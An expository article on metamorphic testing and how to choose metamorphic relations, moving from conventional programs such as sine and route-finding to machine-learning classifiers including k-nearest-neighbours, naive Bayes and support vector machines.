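# Choosing metamorphic relations for testing deep neural networks

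## Testing a program without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody can say what the correct output should be. The tester runs the program on one input, alters that input in a controlled way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for conventional programs such as search and route-finding routines. Testers have since applied it to neural networks, the layered models behind most current image-recognition and language software. The method depends on the rule for how the two outputs should be related. A program usually has many such rules, each of which misses some faults, and for a neural network it is often unclear whether a proposed rule is true.

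### The oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the program's output for a given input is correct. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a clerk with a calculator. For a program that finds the shortest route through a large road network, there may be no usable oracle, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions and nobody can list them all. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs of this kind non-testable, because people write them to find answers they don't already have.

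In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that researchers spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but paid much less attention to checking the outputs. Generating a million inputs is little help if a tester must judge a million outputs by hand. One old remedy is to have a second team write the program independently and compare the two versions. This doubles the work and suits neural networks badly, because two well-trained networks can still disagree about a particular picture.

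### Why a trained classifier has no oracle

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Its developers write a learning program, not the rules for telling cats from lorries. They give this program training data, a collection of examples that each have a label stating the right category, usually assigned by a person. The learning program produces the model, which does the classifying. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, consider the oracle problem particularly severe for such systems. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, explain why from the position of a tester who has to approve a finished classifier.

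An image classifier may receive any image as input. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are more than 10^7,000 possible images. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but the classifier will assign every one to a category.

Labels also cost money. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that failures in large language models can be so sparse that a tester may need millions of inputs to gain real confidence, and hiring enough people to label them is often infeasible. Teams that start from somebody else's pre-trained model usually have no labelled data to test it with, because they needed none to build their product.

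A wrong figure in a payroll program is a bug, but nobody expects a classifier to be right every time, so one misclassified photograph doesn't show that the code is faulty. Dwarakanath and colleagues show an image that their classifier put into a plainly wrong category with a score of 0.882. The cause could be poor training data, an unsuitable design, a wrong pattern that the algorithm learned, or a mistake in the code. To know that the code was at fault, a tester would have to know whether a correct implementation, given the same training data, would have produced the same category and score. No one can work that out by hand. According to the paper, developers almost always blame the data and collect more, which is wasted effort if the code is at fault.

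### How a metamorphic test runs

The 1998 report began from a different complaint, that testers learned nothing further from tests the program had passed. One of its examples is a binary search, a routine that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, the routine correctly answers "position 6". But the code has a bug that makes it skip one element too many when it moves to the upper half. The report uses the correct answer to construct the next tests. If 25 is at position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7. The faulty routine reports that neither is in the list.

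A metamorphic relation (from here on, a relation) generalises this trick. It has two parts: an input transformation, which says how to change the input, and an output relation, which says how the outputs must then compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication,

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

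where f is the function that the program is supposed to compute. If the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. Some relations need more than two inputs, and in some, as in the binary search, the changed input depends on the first output.

If all roads run both ways, swapping the start and destination in the route-finder should not change the length of the shortest route.

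1. The tester picks a source input by any convenient method, random choice included: a map, a start *a* and a destination *b*. The program returns a route of length 34.
2. The input transformation produces the follow-up input: the same map, from *b* to *a*. The program returns a length of, say, 36.
3. The tester compares the two outputs against the output relation, which here demands equality.
4. Since 34 and 36 differ, the verdict is a violation, and the program has a fault.

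The tester found this violation without knowing the true shortest distance. The violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. If both runs had returned 36, the test would have passed, even if the true distance were 34.

A metamorphic relation does not have to require equal outputs. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held. A relation must, however, involve at least two different inputs. The sine of any number lies between −1 and 1, but *Metamorphic Testing*, a review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), does not count this useful property as a metamorphic relation because it concerns one input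 at a time.

A tester only has to write a relation once, and a machine can then apply it to as many source inputs as the tester generates. This is the main economic argument for the method.

### The sine function, and why the choice of relation matters

Suppose a program should compute sin x, and the tester runs it on x = 1.234 without knowing the answer (about 0.944). The tester can still check the program using a relation from school trigonometry, sin(π − x) = sin x. The follow-up input is π − 1.234, or about 1.908, and the two outputs should agree up to rounding.

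Now suppose a fault makes the program return 2 sin x. It gives 1.888 for both the source input and the follow-up input, so the relation holds and the test misses the fault. A different relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, exposes the fault because the squares of the program's outputs for x and π/2 − x add up to 4.

That does not make the second relation better. Suppose the program returns cos x. The first relation catches this fault because the outputs are 0.330 and −0.330, but the second misses it because cos²x + cos²(π/2 − x) also equals 1.

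A third relation, which Segura and colleagues mention as an early example of a related technique, is the rule for the sine of a sum: sin(a + b) = sin a · sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a) · sin b. It takes five runs of the program instead of two and catches both faults, but it can miss others.

| What the faulty program returns | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
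| 2 sin x | holds | violated | violated |
| cos x | violated | holds | violated |
| −sin x | holds | holds | violated |
| always 0 | holds | violated | holds |
| sin 5x | holds | holds | holds |

The program in the last row, which returns sin 5x, is contrived. It gives −0.113 at x = 1.234, which is badly wrong, yet it satisfies all three relations for every input. A correct program must satisfy the relations, but an incorrect one may too, so passing every relation on the list does not prove a program correct. Chen and colleagues add in their review that a complete list is almost impossible to obtain in practice.

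The row for "always 0" has a close counterpart in language models. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* describes a test that uses two edits to a question. One adds a redundant clause, so the answer must stay the same. The other alters a condition, for example by reversing a comparison, so the answer should normally change. A tester who used only the first edit would miss a model that repeats a memorised answer even when the condition changes.

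Compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can run, show the same effect at a larger scale. One team of researchers used metamorphic testing to find a single fault in the widely used GCC compiler. Another team later found more than a hundred in GCC and a second compiler, LLVM, using a simple relation: deleting the statements that a program never executes on some input should not change how the compiled program behaves on that input. The comparison is loose because the two teams' efforts also differed in other ways, but Chen and colleagues take it as evidence of how much the choice of relation matters. There are guidelines for choosing relations for ordinary software, but in 2018 Chen and colleagues still judged them qualitative and rather subjective.

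### Mutants

The faulty sine programs above are mutants, which are copies of a program with one deliberate fault in each. A relation kills a mutant if testing with that relation produces a violation. A table like the one above, with mutants on one side and relations on the other, is called a kill table. Researchers can use mutants to score relations because they know in advance that every mutant is wrong.

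In mutation testing of ordinary code, the inserted faults are usually small changes to the program's text. *Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing* describes an experiment on edge-detection software in which the researchers replaced logical operators (such as "and" with "or") or relational ones (such as "less than" with "less than or equal to"). Metamorphic testing detected up to 90% of the faulty versions. Such percentages depend on the faults chosen, and a relation that detects every inserted fault can still miss the mistakes programmers really make. With a neural network, researchers can insert faults in the training data or the finished model as well as the code.

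### The parts of a neural network that a test can observe

**Training** turns a learning program and a set of labelled examples into a working model. The program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the answers are, adjusts the network to make them slightly less wrong, and repeats this many thousands of times.

These adjustments change numbers called **weights**. A network multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results and passes them on through further layers, so the weights and the design of the layers together determine what it computes. Learning programs usually start from random weights, so two training runs of the same correct code can produce different networks.

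A **softmax score** is the number between 0 and 1 that a classifier assigns to each category. The network produces a raw number zᵢ for each category, and softmax converts it to e^zᵢ divided by the sum of all the e^zⱼ, so that the scores add up to 1. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "lorry" become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A classifier is not guaranteed to be right nine times out of ten when its score is 0.9, even though the scores look like probabilities.

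The **loss** measures how wrong an answer is, and the goal of training is to make it small. A common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct category. If the picture in the example shows a cat, the loss is 0.41, and if it shows a lorry, the loss is 2.41.

An output relation for a classifier can compare categories, scores or losses, and the choice affects what a test can catch. If the score for "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 between the source input and the follow-up input, a tester who compares only the categories will see no difference.

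### Is the code right, or is the model good enough?

The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as "building the product right" and validation as "building the right product". For a learning system, verification checks whether the code faithfully implements the learning algorithm, and validation checks whether the trained model behaves as its users need. A system can easily pass one check and fail the other, because correct code can produce a useless model from bad data, and a model can perform tolerably despite a bug.

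Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) tested classification programs using mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberately added faults. They concluded that good results in cross-validation (training repeatedly on part of the labelled data and scoring on the rest) are not enough to show that a program is correct, and recommended using metamorphic testing as well.

Relations can serve either purpose, depending on where they come from. Consider the k-nearest-neighbours algorithm, which classifies an item by a vote among the most similar training examples. The usual measure of similarity adds up differences over all the measurements, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Reordering the measurements in the same way throughout the data should therefore not change the classification. If it does, the code probably has a mistake. This relation is for verification because it follows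 from the algorithm.

Users of k-nearest-neighbours also told researchers that they expected the order of the category labels not to affect the result. The program violated this relation because the algorithm itself does not have the property, not because of a coding error. The violation was still useful evidence about whether the algorithm suited its users, and Chen and colleagues trace the use of metamorphic testing for validation to this episode.

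Relations for validation are less certain because they rest on expectations about the world. Replacing a word in a film review with a synonym should not change whether a model classifies the review as favourable, but synonyms are seldom exact, and some replacements change the meaning enough to justify a different classification. A relation is valid only for inputs on which its output relation should hold. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations from their tests of language models by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. Most of the rest came from imprecise language, such as a paraphrase that changed the meaning or two different answers that were both acceptable.

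## How relations are chosen for ordinary programs, and what does not carry over

For most of the method's history, testers found relations by thinking about programs they knew well. Of the 119 papers on metamorphic testing from 1998 to 2015 that Segura and colleagues collected, 49% applied the method to a particular kind of software and only 19% dealt with constructing relations. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Towey, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a rapidly increasing number of studies that generate relations systematically. These methods use things that most ordinary programs have, such as a specification, readable code or a collection of tests, but a neural network has few of these in a usable form.

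### Advice on picking good relations

The oldest guideline is for testers who know several relations but lack the time to use them all. In *Case Studies on the Selection of Useful Relations in Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2004) compared relations chosen from theoretical knowledge of the problem with relations chosen by examining the program's algorithm. They concluded that theoretical knowledge alone did not identify the good relations, and advised testers to prefer those that make the program run very differently on the follow-up input than on the source input.

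The sine function shows why this might help. Suppose a sine routine begins by subtracting full turns until the angle lies between 0 and 360 degrees. It then does the same calculation for 410 degrees as for 50 degrees. A mistake in that calculation produces the same wrong answer both times, so sin(x + 360) = sin x holds and the test passes. The relation sin(x + 180) = −sin x has a better chance of exposing the mistake, because 230 degrees may send the routine through a different part of its code.

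Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013), in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities*, give three general explanations for how a faulty program can satisfy a relation that requires equal outputs. Both runs may miss the faulty code, one run may reach it and give the right answer by luck, or both may reach it and go wrong in the same way. The first and third are more likely when the two runs are similar.

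The 2004 paper did not define "different", and Cao and colleagues measured it as a distance, the number of branches that only one of the two runs used. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point. If the source run uses branches 1, 2 and 4 and the follow-up run uses 1, 3 and 4, the distance is 2. They tried this and five similar measures on seven packages of faulty programs, ranging from small student exercises to versions of the Unix tools grep, sed and bash. Relations with larger average distances exposed faults more often, and the correlation was strong. Segura and colleagues also report a smaller study that used code coverage to measure the difference. It found a strong correlation in only one of its two programs, so the guideline holds only as a tendency.

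Mayer and Guderlei (2006) challenged the other half of the 2004 advice, about looking inside the program. For *An Empirical Study on the Selection of Good Metamorphic Relations*, they inserted faults into six programs that compute the determinant of a matrix. Segura and colleagues report that relations close to the way a program did its calculation had limited power, as did simple equalities and linear equations, while the good relations drew on what a determinant means. One such property is that the determinant of a product of two matrices equals the product of their determinants. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because a relation that mirrors the program's own method tends to take both runs through the same steps, which the 2004 guideline warns against.

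A tester can also save effort by dropping relations that are subsumed by others. One relation subsumes another if every program that breaks the second also breaks the first. For a sine program with x in degrees, sin(x + 360) = sin x subsumes sin(x + 720) = sin x. If the outputs for 50 and 770 degrees differ, the output for 410 degrees must differ from at least one of them, and either difference breaks the first relation. This guarantee holds over all possible inputs, so on a limited set of test inputs the redundant relation might still catch a fault that the first one misses.

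Relations also differ in tightness, meaning how hard it is to satisfy them by chance. A program that returned random numbers would almost never satisfy sin x = sin(π − x) but would nearly always satisfy sin x ≠ sin(π − x/2).

### Ninety-nine relations from students

None of this advice covers how many relations a tester needs. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) approached that question by measuring how close a set of relations comes to a true oracle. The study used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, including one that multiplies sparse matrices and one that packs items into several knapsacks. Students who knew nothing of metamorphic testing took a three-hour training session, then worked alone, with ninety minutes per program to write down as many relations as they could.

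Together the students found 99 distinct valid relations. They also proposed 11 invalid ones, which a trainer could usually reject in under a minute by reading them. The valid relations exposed three real faults in the published code of two programs before the main experiment began.

The researchers corrected these faults and generated between 212 and 1,905 mutants of each program. They then compared three ways of testing, each with about a thousand inputs. Random testing without an oracle could notice only crashes. Random testing with an oracle compared each mutant's output with the output of the corrected program. Metamorphic testing looked for crashes and violations. The score for a set of relations was

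M = (n_MT − n_c) / (n_o − n_c),

where n_MT is the number of mutants that metamorphic testing detected, n_c the number that crashed under random testing, and n_o the number that random testing with the oracle detected. If 100 mutants crash, the oracle detects 500 and the relations detect 460, then M is 360/400, or 0.9.

Individual relations varied widely, with 19 of the 99 scoring at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scoring below 0.1. Small sets were much more dependable. On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes caught mutants that the thousand random inputs had missed.

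The weakest sets seemed to consist of relations about the same property of the program. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked four experienced assessors to group each program's relations by their own idea of similarity. The assessors often disagreed, and for one program they made anywhere from four to ten groups. Even so, picking each relation from a different group beat picking at random in 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program. The sets picked from different groups detected more mutants on average, with less variation.

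This is encouraging for anyone testing a small program with a clear specification. It helped that the students already understood the problems the programs solved, and that the researchers had a corrected version to compare the mutants with. Neither condition holds for an image classifier.

### Getting relations from specifications, code and tests

The students worked without any procedure. Chen and others developed one, called METRIC, with a supporting tool. The tester starts from the specification and lists the categories that affect the output. For a program that calculates parking fees, these could be the type of vehicle, the day and the length of stay. Each category has several choices, such as "car" and "motorcycle" for the type of vehicle. One choice from every category makes up a complete test frame, an abstract description of an input. The tester takes two frames and considers whether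 their outputs must be related in some way. If the vehicle and the day are the same and only the stay is longer, the fee should not be lower. In a study with 19 participants, which Segura and colleagues summarise, METRIC appeared effective and efficient.

Kanewala and Bieman predicted a function's relations from its control-flow graph, a diagram with an arrow from each step of the program to every step that may come next. Functions with similar graphs may well have similar relations. For instance, a function that loops through a list adding up the numbers and one that loops through it multiplying them both give the same result whatever the order of the list. The researchers labelled functions by hand with the relations they satisfied, and trained a machine-learning model to predict the labels from the graphs. In their first experiment, on 48 mathematical functions, the predicted relations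 detected 655 of 988 inserted faults, or 66%. They later extended the method to 100 functions and six relations.

*Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) uses Python versions of 25 of these functions and keeps the original labels. The table shows how many of the 25 are labeled as satisfying each relation.

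| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output | Functions it applies to, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the elements | none | 23 |
| Add a positive constant | rises or stays the same | 21 |
| Multiply by a positive constant | rises or stays the same | 24 |
| Take the inverse of each element | falls or stays the same | 20 |
| Insert a new element | rises or stays the same | 14 |
| Remove an element | falls or stays the same | 13 |

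Inserting an element cannot lower the maximum of a list, but it can lower the average. For example, inserting 1 into the list 2, 4 lowers the average from 3 to about 2.33. A model that predicts which relations hold for a function must infer such distinctions from the code's structure, and it seems to do so only partly. Duque-Torres and Pfahl (2023), in *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline*, reproduced the original results on Java code, then applied the Java-trained model to Python and C++ functions that did the same things. Accuracy fell significantly, then improved when they retrained the model on graphs from the new languages. The model had apparently learned something about how Java programmers write such functions as well as what the functions compute.

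*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) evolves new relations instead of choosing from a fixed list. It searches for relations with no false positives and as few false negatives as possible. A false positive is a violation when both runs were correct, and a false negative is a pair of runs that satisfies the relation although at least one output was wrong.

Their running example is a function pow(k, e), which raises k to the power e.

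1. A test generator produces source inputs, such as k = −128 and e = 2.
2. Another tool produces mutants of the function.
3. GenMorph picks an input transformation from a list of templates, here "subtract 1 from e".
4. It runs the original function and the mutants on both inputs. The original returns 16,384 and −128. One mutant returns −128 both times.
5. It generates random output relations, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over many generations.
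6. It tries the survivors on fresh inputs and discards any that produce a false positive.

One relation this process produced is pow(k, e − 1) = pow(k, e)/k. The original function satisfies it because 16,384 divided by −128 is −128. The mutant violates it because −128 divided by −128 is 1, not −128. Another candidate, which requires only that the two outputs differ, also separates these runs, but it is invalid because the outputs are equal whenever k is 1. The last step needs fresh inputs to catch such cases.

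While evolving relations, GenMorph maintains two populations of 1,000 candidates, one selected for few false positives and the other for few false negatives. The populations exchange their best members every ten generations. Ayerdi and colleagues tested GenMorph on 23 Java methods from three widely used libraries. The relations it produced killed more than 20% of the mutants, on average, for 18 of the methods, and more than half for 10 of them.

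GenMorph treats whatever the original function does as correct. This suits a team that wants to detect when later changes break something. If the original is already wrong, the search may produce a relation that matches the faulty behavior, so Ayerdi and colleagues note that a person might have to check the results.

Developers have also written down many relations without calling them metamorphic. Xu, Terragni and colleagues (2024) describe a test from a document-layout library that measures the width of the word "wow", sets the word in bold, measures it again, and checks that the bold version is at least as wide. The check does not depend on the word "wow". Their tool, MR-Scout, searches for tests that run methods of the same class on at least two inputs and check a relation between these inputs and outputs. It then replaces the specific input with a parameter so that a machine can supply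 others.

Xu and colleagues used MR-Scout to search 701 open-source projects and found more than 11,000 tests that appeared to contain a metamorphic relation. They checked a random sample of 164 by hand, and 97% did contain one. After filtering, about 97% of the extracted relations worked well on new inputs. Adding the resulting tests to the developers' own raised the share of mutants detected by 9.42%. MR-Scout is the most practical of these methods for a mature project, since somebody who understood the software has already thought about each relation. It finds little where nobody has written such tests.

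### No specification to derive a relation from

In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, one that a tester can deduce logically from the algorithm. The route-finder relation qualifies because on two-way roads every route from *a* to *b* is also a route from *b* to *a*. Any program that violates the relation is therefore faulty.

*HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) gives the equivalent for an image classifier, which is that a picture of a mug still shows a mug after someone blurs it or changes its contrast. This is plainly reasonable, but nobody can deduce it from a definition of a mug because the developers never wrote one.

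A tester could still apply METRIC, with lighting, viewing angle and background as the categories, and it would produce pairs of frames such as the same mug in bright and in dim light. But in the parking example, the specification defines how the fee depends on the length of stay. No document specifies how dark a photograph may become before "mug" stops being the required answer, so testers have to decide for themselves, and they may disagree.

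For ordinary software, Segura and colleagues report that relations for individual components usually detect faults better than relations for the whole system, a result based partly on tests of an image encoder. This finding is hard to apply to the layers of a neural network. Developers don't specify what a given layer should output for a given image, so a tester can say little about how that output should change when the image does. An exception is a property that a layer has by design, whatever its weights are.

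### Code that does not show what the network learned

The code for a layer repeats the same multiplications and additions for each neuron, and what the network has learned is in its weights. Networks of the same design therefore have the same code and the same control-flow graph, even if one is trained to recognise mugs, another skin cancer and a third handwritten letters. Flipping the picture from left to right should not change the output of the first two, but it can turn a b into a d, which the third should distinguish. Kanewala's method would still predict the same relations for all three.

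The guideline about different executions has the same problem. Most classifiers run every image through the same layers in the same order, so the branch distance between two runs is usually zero or close to it, however different the images are. Researchers have tried recording which neurons an input activates instead of which branches it uses. Tambon and colleagues cite evidence that such coverage measures, used alone, do not correlate with how good a set of tests is.

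A method like GenMorph studies a program's behaviour rather than its code, but it assumes that the current behaviour is correct. Suppose a classifier labels mugs as bowls in dim light. A search that treated its outputs as the truth would reject the relation "dimming the picture does not change the category" for producing false positives, even though the tester needs that relation to find the fault. The team has no correct version of the classifier to learn from instead.

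### Training that gives a different model each time

A trained classifier typically gives the same output for the same picture every time, so relations that change only the picture work much as they do for a sine program. Relations that involve training are harder to check. Suppose a tester expects that shuffling the training examples won't change the result, and trains one model on the original order and another on the shuffled order. For a particular photograph, the first model gives "cat" a score of 0.52 and the second gives it 0.47, which changes the answer to "dog". Random starting weights might have made two runs with the same order differ just as much, so the violation doesn't show that the code is wrong.

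Ordinary software also has this problem when it uses random numbers, and Ayerdi and colleagues excluded such methods from their experiment. A tester can sometimes fix the random numbers so that both runs use the same ones. That removes one source of variation, but a shuffled training order still changes which adjustments the network receives first. The alternative, which Guderlei and Mayer proposed for ordinary programs, is to do many more runs and compare them statistically.

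### Violations with more than one possible cause

Even a calculator can produce a violation that is hard to interpret. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small program that adds, subtracts and multiplies two whole numbers. They applied four relations to 100 random pairs of digits from 0 to 9. One relation was that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the output. For addition, this held in 99% of cases. It failed only when both inputs were 0, because 0 + 0 stays 0 whatever the multiplier, so the violation came from the relation and not from a bug in the program.

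Another relation was that adding the same constant to both inputs should leave the output unchanged. This relation holds for subtraction, since (7 + 3) − (5 + 3) equals 7 − 5, but not for addition, where the program violated it every time.

Duque-Torres and colleagues tried to turn such patterns into hints for the tester. They log the inputs and verdict of every run and search the log for association rules, which have the form "if the inputs have this property, the relation fails". The measures used to rate a rule include its support, the share of all runs in which the property and the failure occur together, and its confidence, the share of runs with the property that also fail. For example, the rule "if both inputs are 0, the multiplication relation fails for addition" would have a support of 1% and a confidence of 100%. The tester could then restrict the relation to inputs that are not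 both 0.

Their larger method, MetaTrimmer, applies the same idea to the 25 Python functions in the table above. It treats a relation as inapplicable to a function that violates it on all the test data, and as applicable to one that never violates it. If the function violates the relation on only some of the data, a person inspects the data to find the range of inputs on which the relation holds. Unlike Kanewala's predictions, this requires no labelled functions, and it allows for a relation that is valid on only part of the input space.

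This approach has a weakness because the log comes from the program under test. Suppose the programmer had typed a minus sign instead of a plus sign in the addition function. In the log, adding a constant to both inputs would then never change the output, so that relation would seem to fit. Swapping the two inputs would violate the expected equality in about nine cases out of ten, and a tester who trusted the log might conclude that order matters in addition. Duque-Torres and colleagues have the tester look for obvious faults first to guard against this, which works because everybody knows what addition is. Duque-Torres and Pfahl acknowledge that interpreting violations is still largely manual.

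For networks, a violation can also come from the training data. Suppose a classifier recognises a mug in a photograph but calls it a bowl after the tester darkens the picture. The code that prepares pictures for the network might have a bug that distorts dark ones, the training data might include hardly any mugs in dim light, or the tester might have darkened the picture so much that a person couldn't identify the mug either. The violation looks the same in all three cases, but the first requires fixing the code, the second requires adding photographs of mugs in dim light, and the third requires darkening the picture less.

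The inputs on which a relation holds are also harder to identify. A calculator has two inputs, so "both are 0" fully describes the exception. Even a small colour picture consists of thousands of numbers, and there is no such simple way to describe, in terms of those numbers, which pictures remain recognisable after darkening. A person can judge each picture, but that gives up much of the labour saved by checking outputs automatically. The trainers in Liu and colleagues' experiment could reject an invalid relation for good after reading it for a minute, whereas reading "darkening does not change the category" gives little indication of which pictures it holds for.

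Even a good classifier, say one that is right 95% of the time, will sometimes get the source picture right and the follow-up picture wrong when the relation is valid and the code has no bugs. The tester therefore has to look at how often violations occur and decide what rate is too high, since the relation doesn't set that threshold.

### Transformations that change the right answer

A photograph of a mug still shows a mug after a 180-degree rotation, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. A classifier that correctly changes its answer from 6 to 9 therefore violates the relation "rotation does not change the category".

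For ordinary programs, testers handle such exceptions with preconditions, which restrict the source inputs on which a relation applies. For example, the route-finder relation requires that all roads run both ways, and a program can check this on the map before the test. The precondition for rotation would be that the picture doesn't show a 6 or a 9. To check it, the tester must know which digit the picture shows, which is what the classifier is meant to determine. Labelled pictures solve this problem, but then the tester can't use unlabelled ones.

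Blurring, darkening and distorting images raise a similar problem as the changes get stronger. A slight blur is harmless, but a strong one makes the image unrecognizable. Tambon and colleagues observe that researchers often don't check whether the test images they generate are still valid, and that many of these images are effectively noise to the model. Automatic checks exist, including one in HOMRS, but they rely on approximations of what a normal picture looks like.

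Because of this obstacle, following the 2004 guideline can also make a test less reliable. A larger change to the input is more likely to make the network behave differently and so reveal a weakness, but it is also more likely to make the expected answer wrong. With sin(x + 180) = −sin x, a tester can use an angle as far from the original as the relation allows, because trigonometry guarantees the result. With photographs, the change must be large enough to test the network but small enough that a violation still indicates a fault, and the useful range probably differs from one picture to the next.

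### Relations that require retraining

Liu and colleagues could run each of up to 1,905 mutants about a thousand times because every run was short. GenMorph's search used up to 9,000 correct and 9,000 incorrect runs for each method. Running a trained classifier on an image is also quick, so testers can use similar numbers of runs for relations that change only the image.

For a relation about the learning program, the input includes the training data, so each follow-up input means training a new model. Dwarakanath and colleagues had to do this for some of the relations they used on their image classifier. Suppose a tester wants to find which of ten such relations detects faults best, using twenty mutants of the training code. Each mutant needs one source model and ten follow-up models, which makes 220 training runs, or 1,100 if the tester repeats everything five times to allow for random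 variation. At an hour each, the 1,100 runs would occupy one machine for about 46 days, and many networks take far longer to train. Methods that rank relations by trying them on many mutants therefore need the most computation for the relations that come closest to the deducible kind.

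## Relations derived from the learning algorithm: a ResNet image classifier

The algorithm that trains an image classifier has an exact definition, even though the objects it learns to recognise, such as mugs, do not. Testers can deduce relations from that definition much as they do for a route-finder, and a violation then points to a mistake in the code. These relations serve only to verify that the code implements the algorithm correctly, since a classifier can satisfy all of them and still label every mug as a bowl.

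### Relations for older learning programs

In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), Christian Murphy and three colleagues at Columbia University drew up an early list of six classes of change to a learning program's input: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing its order, inserting an item and removing one. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) summarises what the team found in real programs. One was PAYL, which learns the usual mix of byte values in a network's traffic and raises an alert when a message looks unusual. The mix does not depend on order, so shuffling a message's bytes should not change the result. The team had no access to PAYL's source code, but its tests exposed two defects, a missing alert and an alert of the wrong type.

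Shuffling the training examples changed the output of SVM-Light, a program that trains a classifier called a support vector machine, although in theory the algorithm gives the same answer for any order. A researcher familiar with the program told the team that SVM-Light works on subsets of the data because working on all of it at once is slow. It then merges the results and stops when further improvement becomes small enough. A relation deduced from the textbook algorithm can therefore fail in a program that works as its programmers intended.

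Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, wrote down eleven relations that users might expect of any classifier, then worked out which ones particular algorithms must satisfy. For k-nearest-neighbours, one relation multiplies every measurement by a constant c and adds a constant d. If a training example has the measurements s₁, s₂, … and the new item has a₁, a₂, …, the distance between them becomes

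√Σ[(c·sⱼ + d) − (c·aⱼ + d)]² = |c| · √Σ(sⱼ − aⱼ)².

Every distance changes by the same factor, so the nearest examples remain the nearest and the classification can't change.

This proof covers a change to all the measurements, but the relation as Xie and colleagues word it also allows a change to only some of them, which needs an extra condition. Suppose the new item is at (0, 0) and the training examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The example at (1, 0) is nearer, but if the tester triples only the first measurement, it moves to (3, 0) and the other becomes nearer, unless the program first puts all measurements on a common scale.

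Five of the eleven relations fail for some numbers of neighbours. For example, deleting a class that lost the vote can change the prediction. Suppose three neighbours vote, one each for A, B and C, and the program breaks the tie in favour of A. If the tester deletes every C example, the next nearest example becomes the third neighbour, and if it belongs to B, then B wins by two votes to one. This can't happen when only one neighbour votes, because deleting C doesn't remove the nearest example. Xie and colleagues therefore used these five relations only with a single neighbour.

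They tested Weka, a widely used open-source machine-learning package. Its nearest-neighbour code satisfied all the relations it had to, but its naive Bayes code did not. Naive Bayes works out how probable each measurement is for each class and multiplies the probabilities. One cause of the violations was rounding. Given the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, Weka calculated the average gap between neighbouring distinct values, 2.67, and rounded each value to a multiple of it. Deleting a class changes the average gap, and so changes the rounded values of the remaining data.

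Another cause was a correction that adds one to the count of every class. With eight examples and six classes, it gave a class with no examples a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Xie and colleagues counted this as a defect and advised making the correction optional. But statisticians use it routinely, so, as with SVM-Light, whether the violation reveals a fault depends on which version of the algorithm the tester takes as the definition.

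Xie and colleagues also made mutants of Weka. Their relations killed 19 of the 24 nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of the 26 naive Bayes mutants. In one mutant, the line that should add each squared difference to a running total replaced the total instead, so the distance between two items depended only on the last measurement. On well-separated data this faulty classifier was wrong 1.55% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the original. A developer could easily accept a 1.55% error rate, but six of the relations exposed the fault.

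### A proof for the support vector machine

Dwarakanath and colleagues, who worked at the consultancy Accenture, tested two image classifiers in 2018. The simpler one was a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes. The sign of its score shows which side of the boundary an item falls on, and the size of the score shows how far away it is. The score for an item x is

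D(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how alike two items are. Training finds the numbers αᵢ by minimising

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ,

subject to Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C, where C is a constant that the developer sets.

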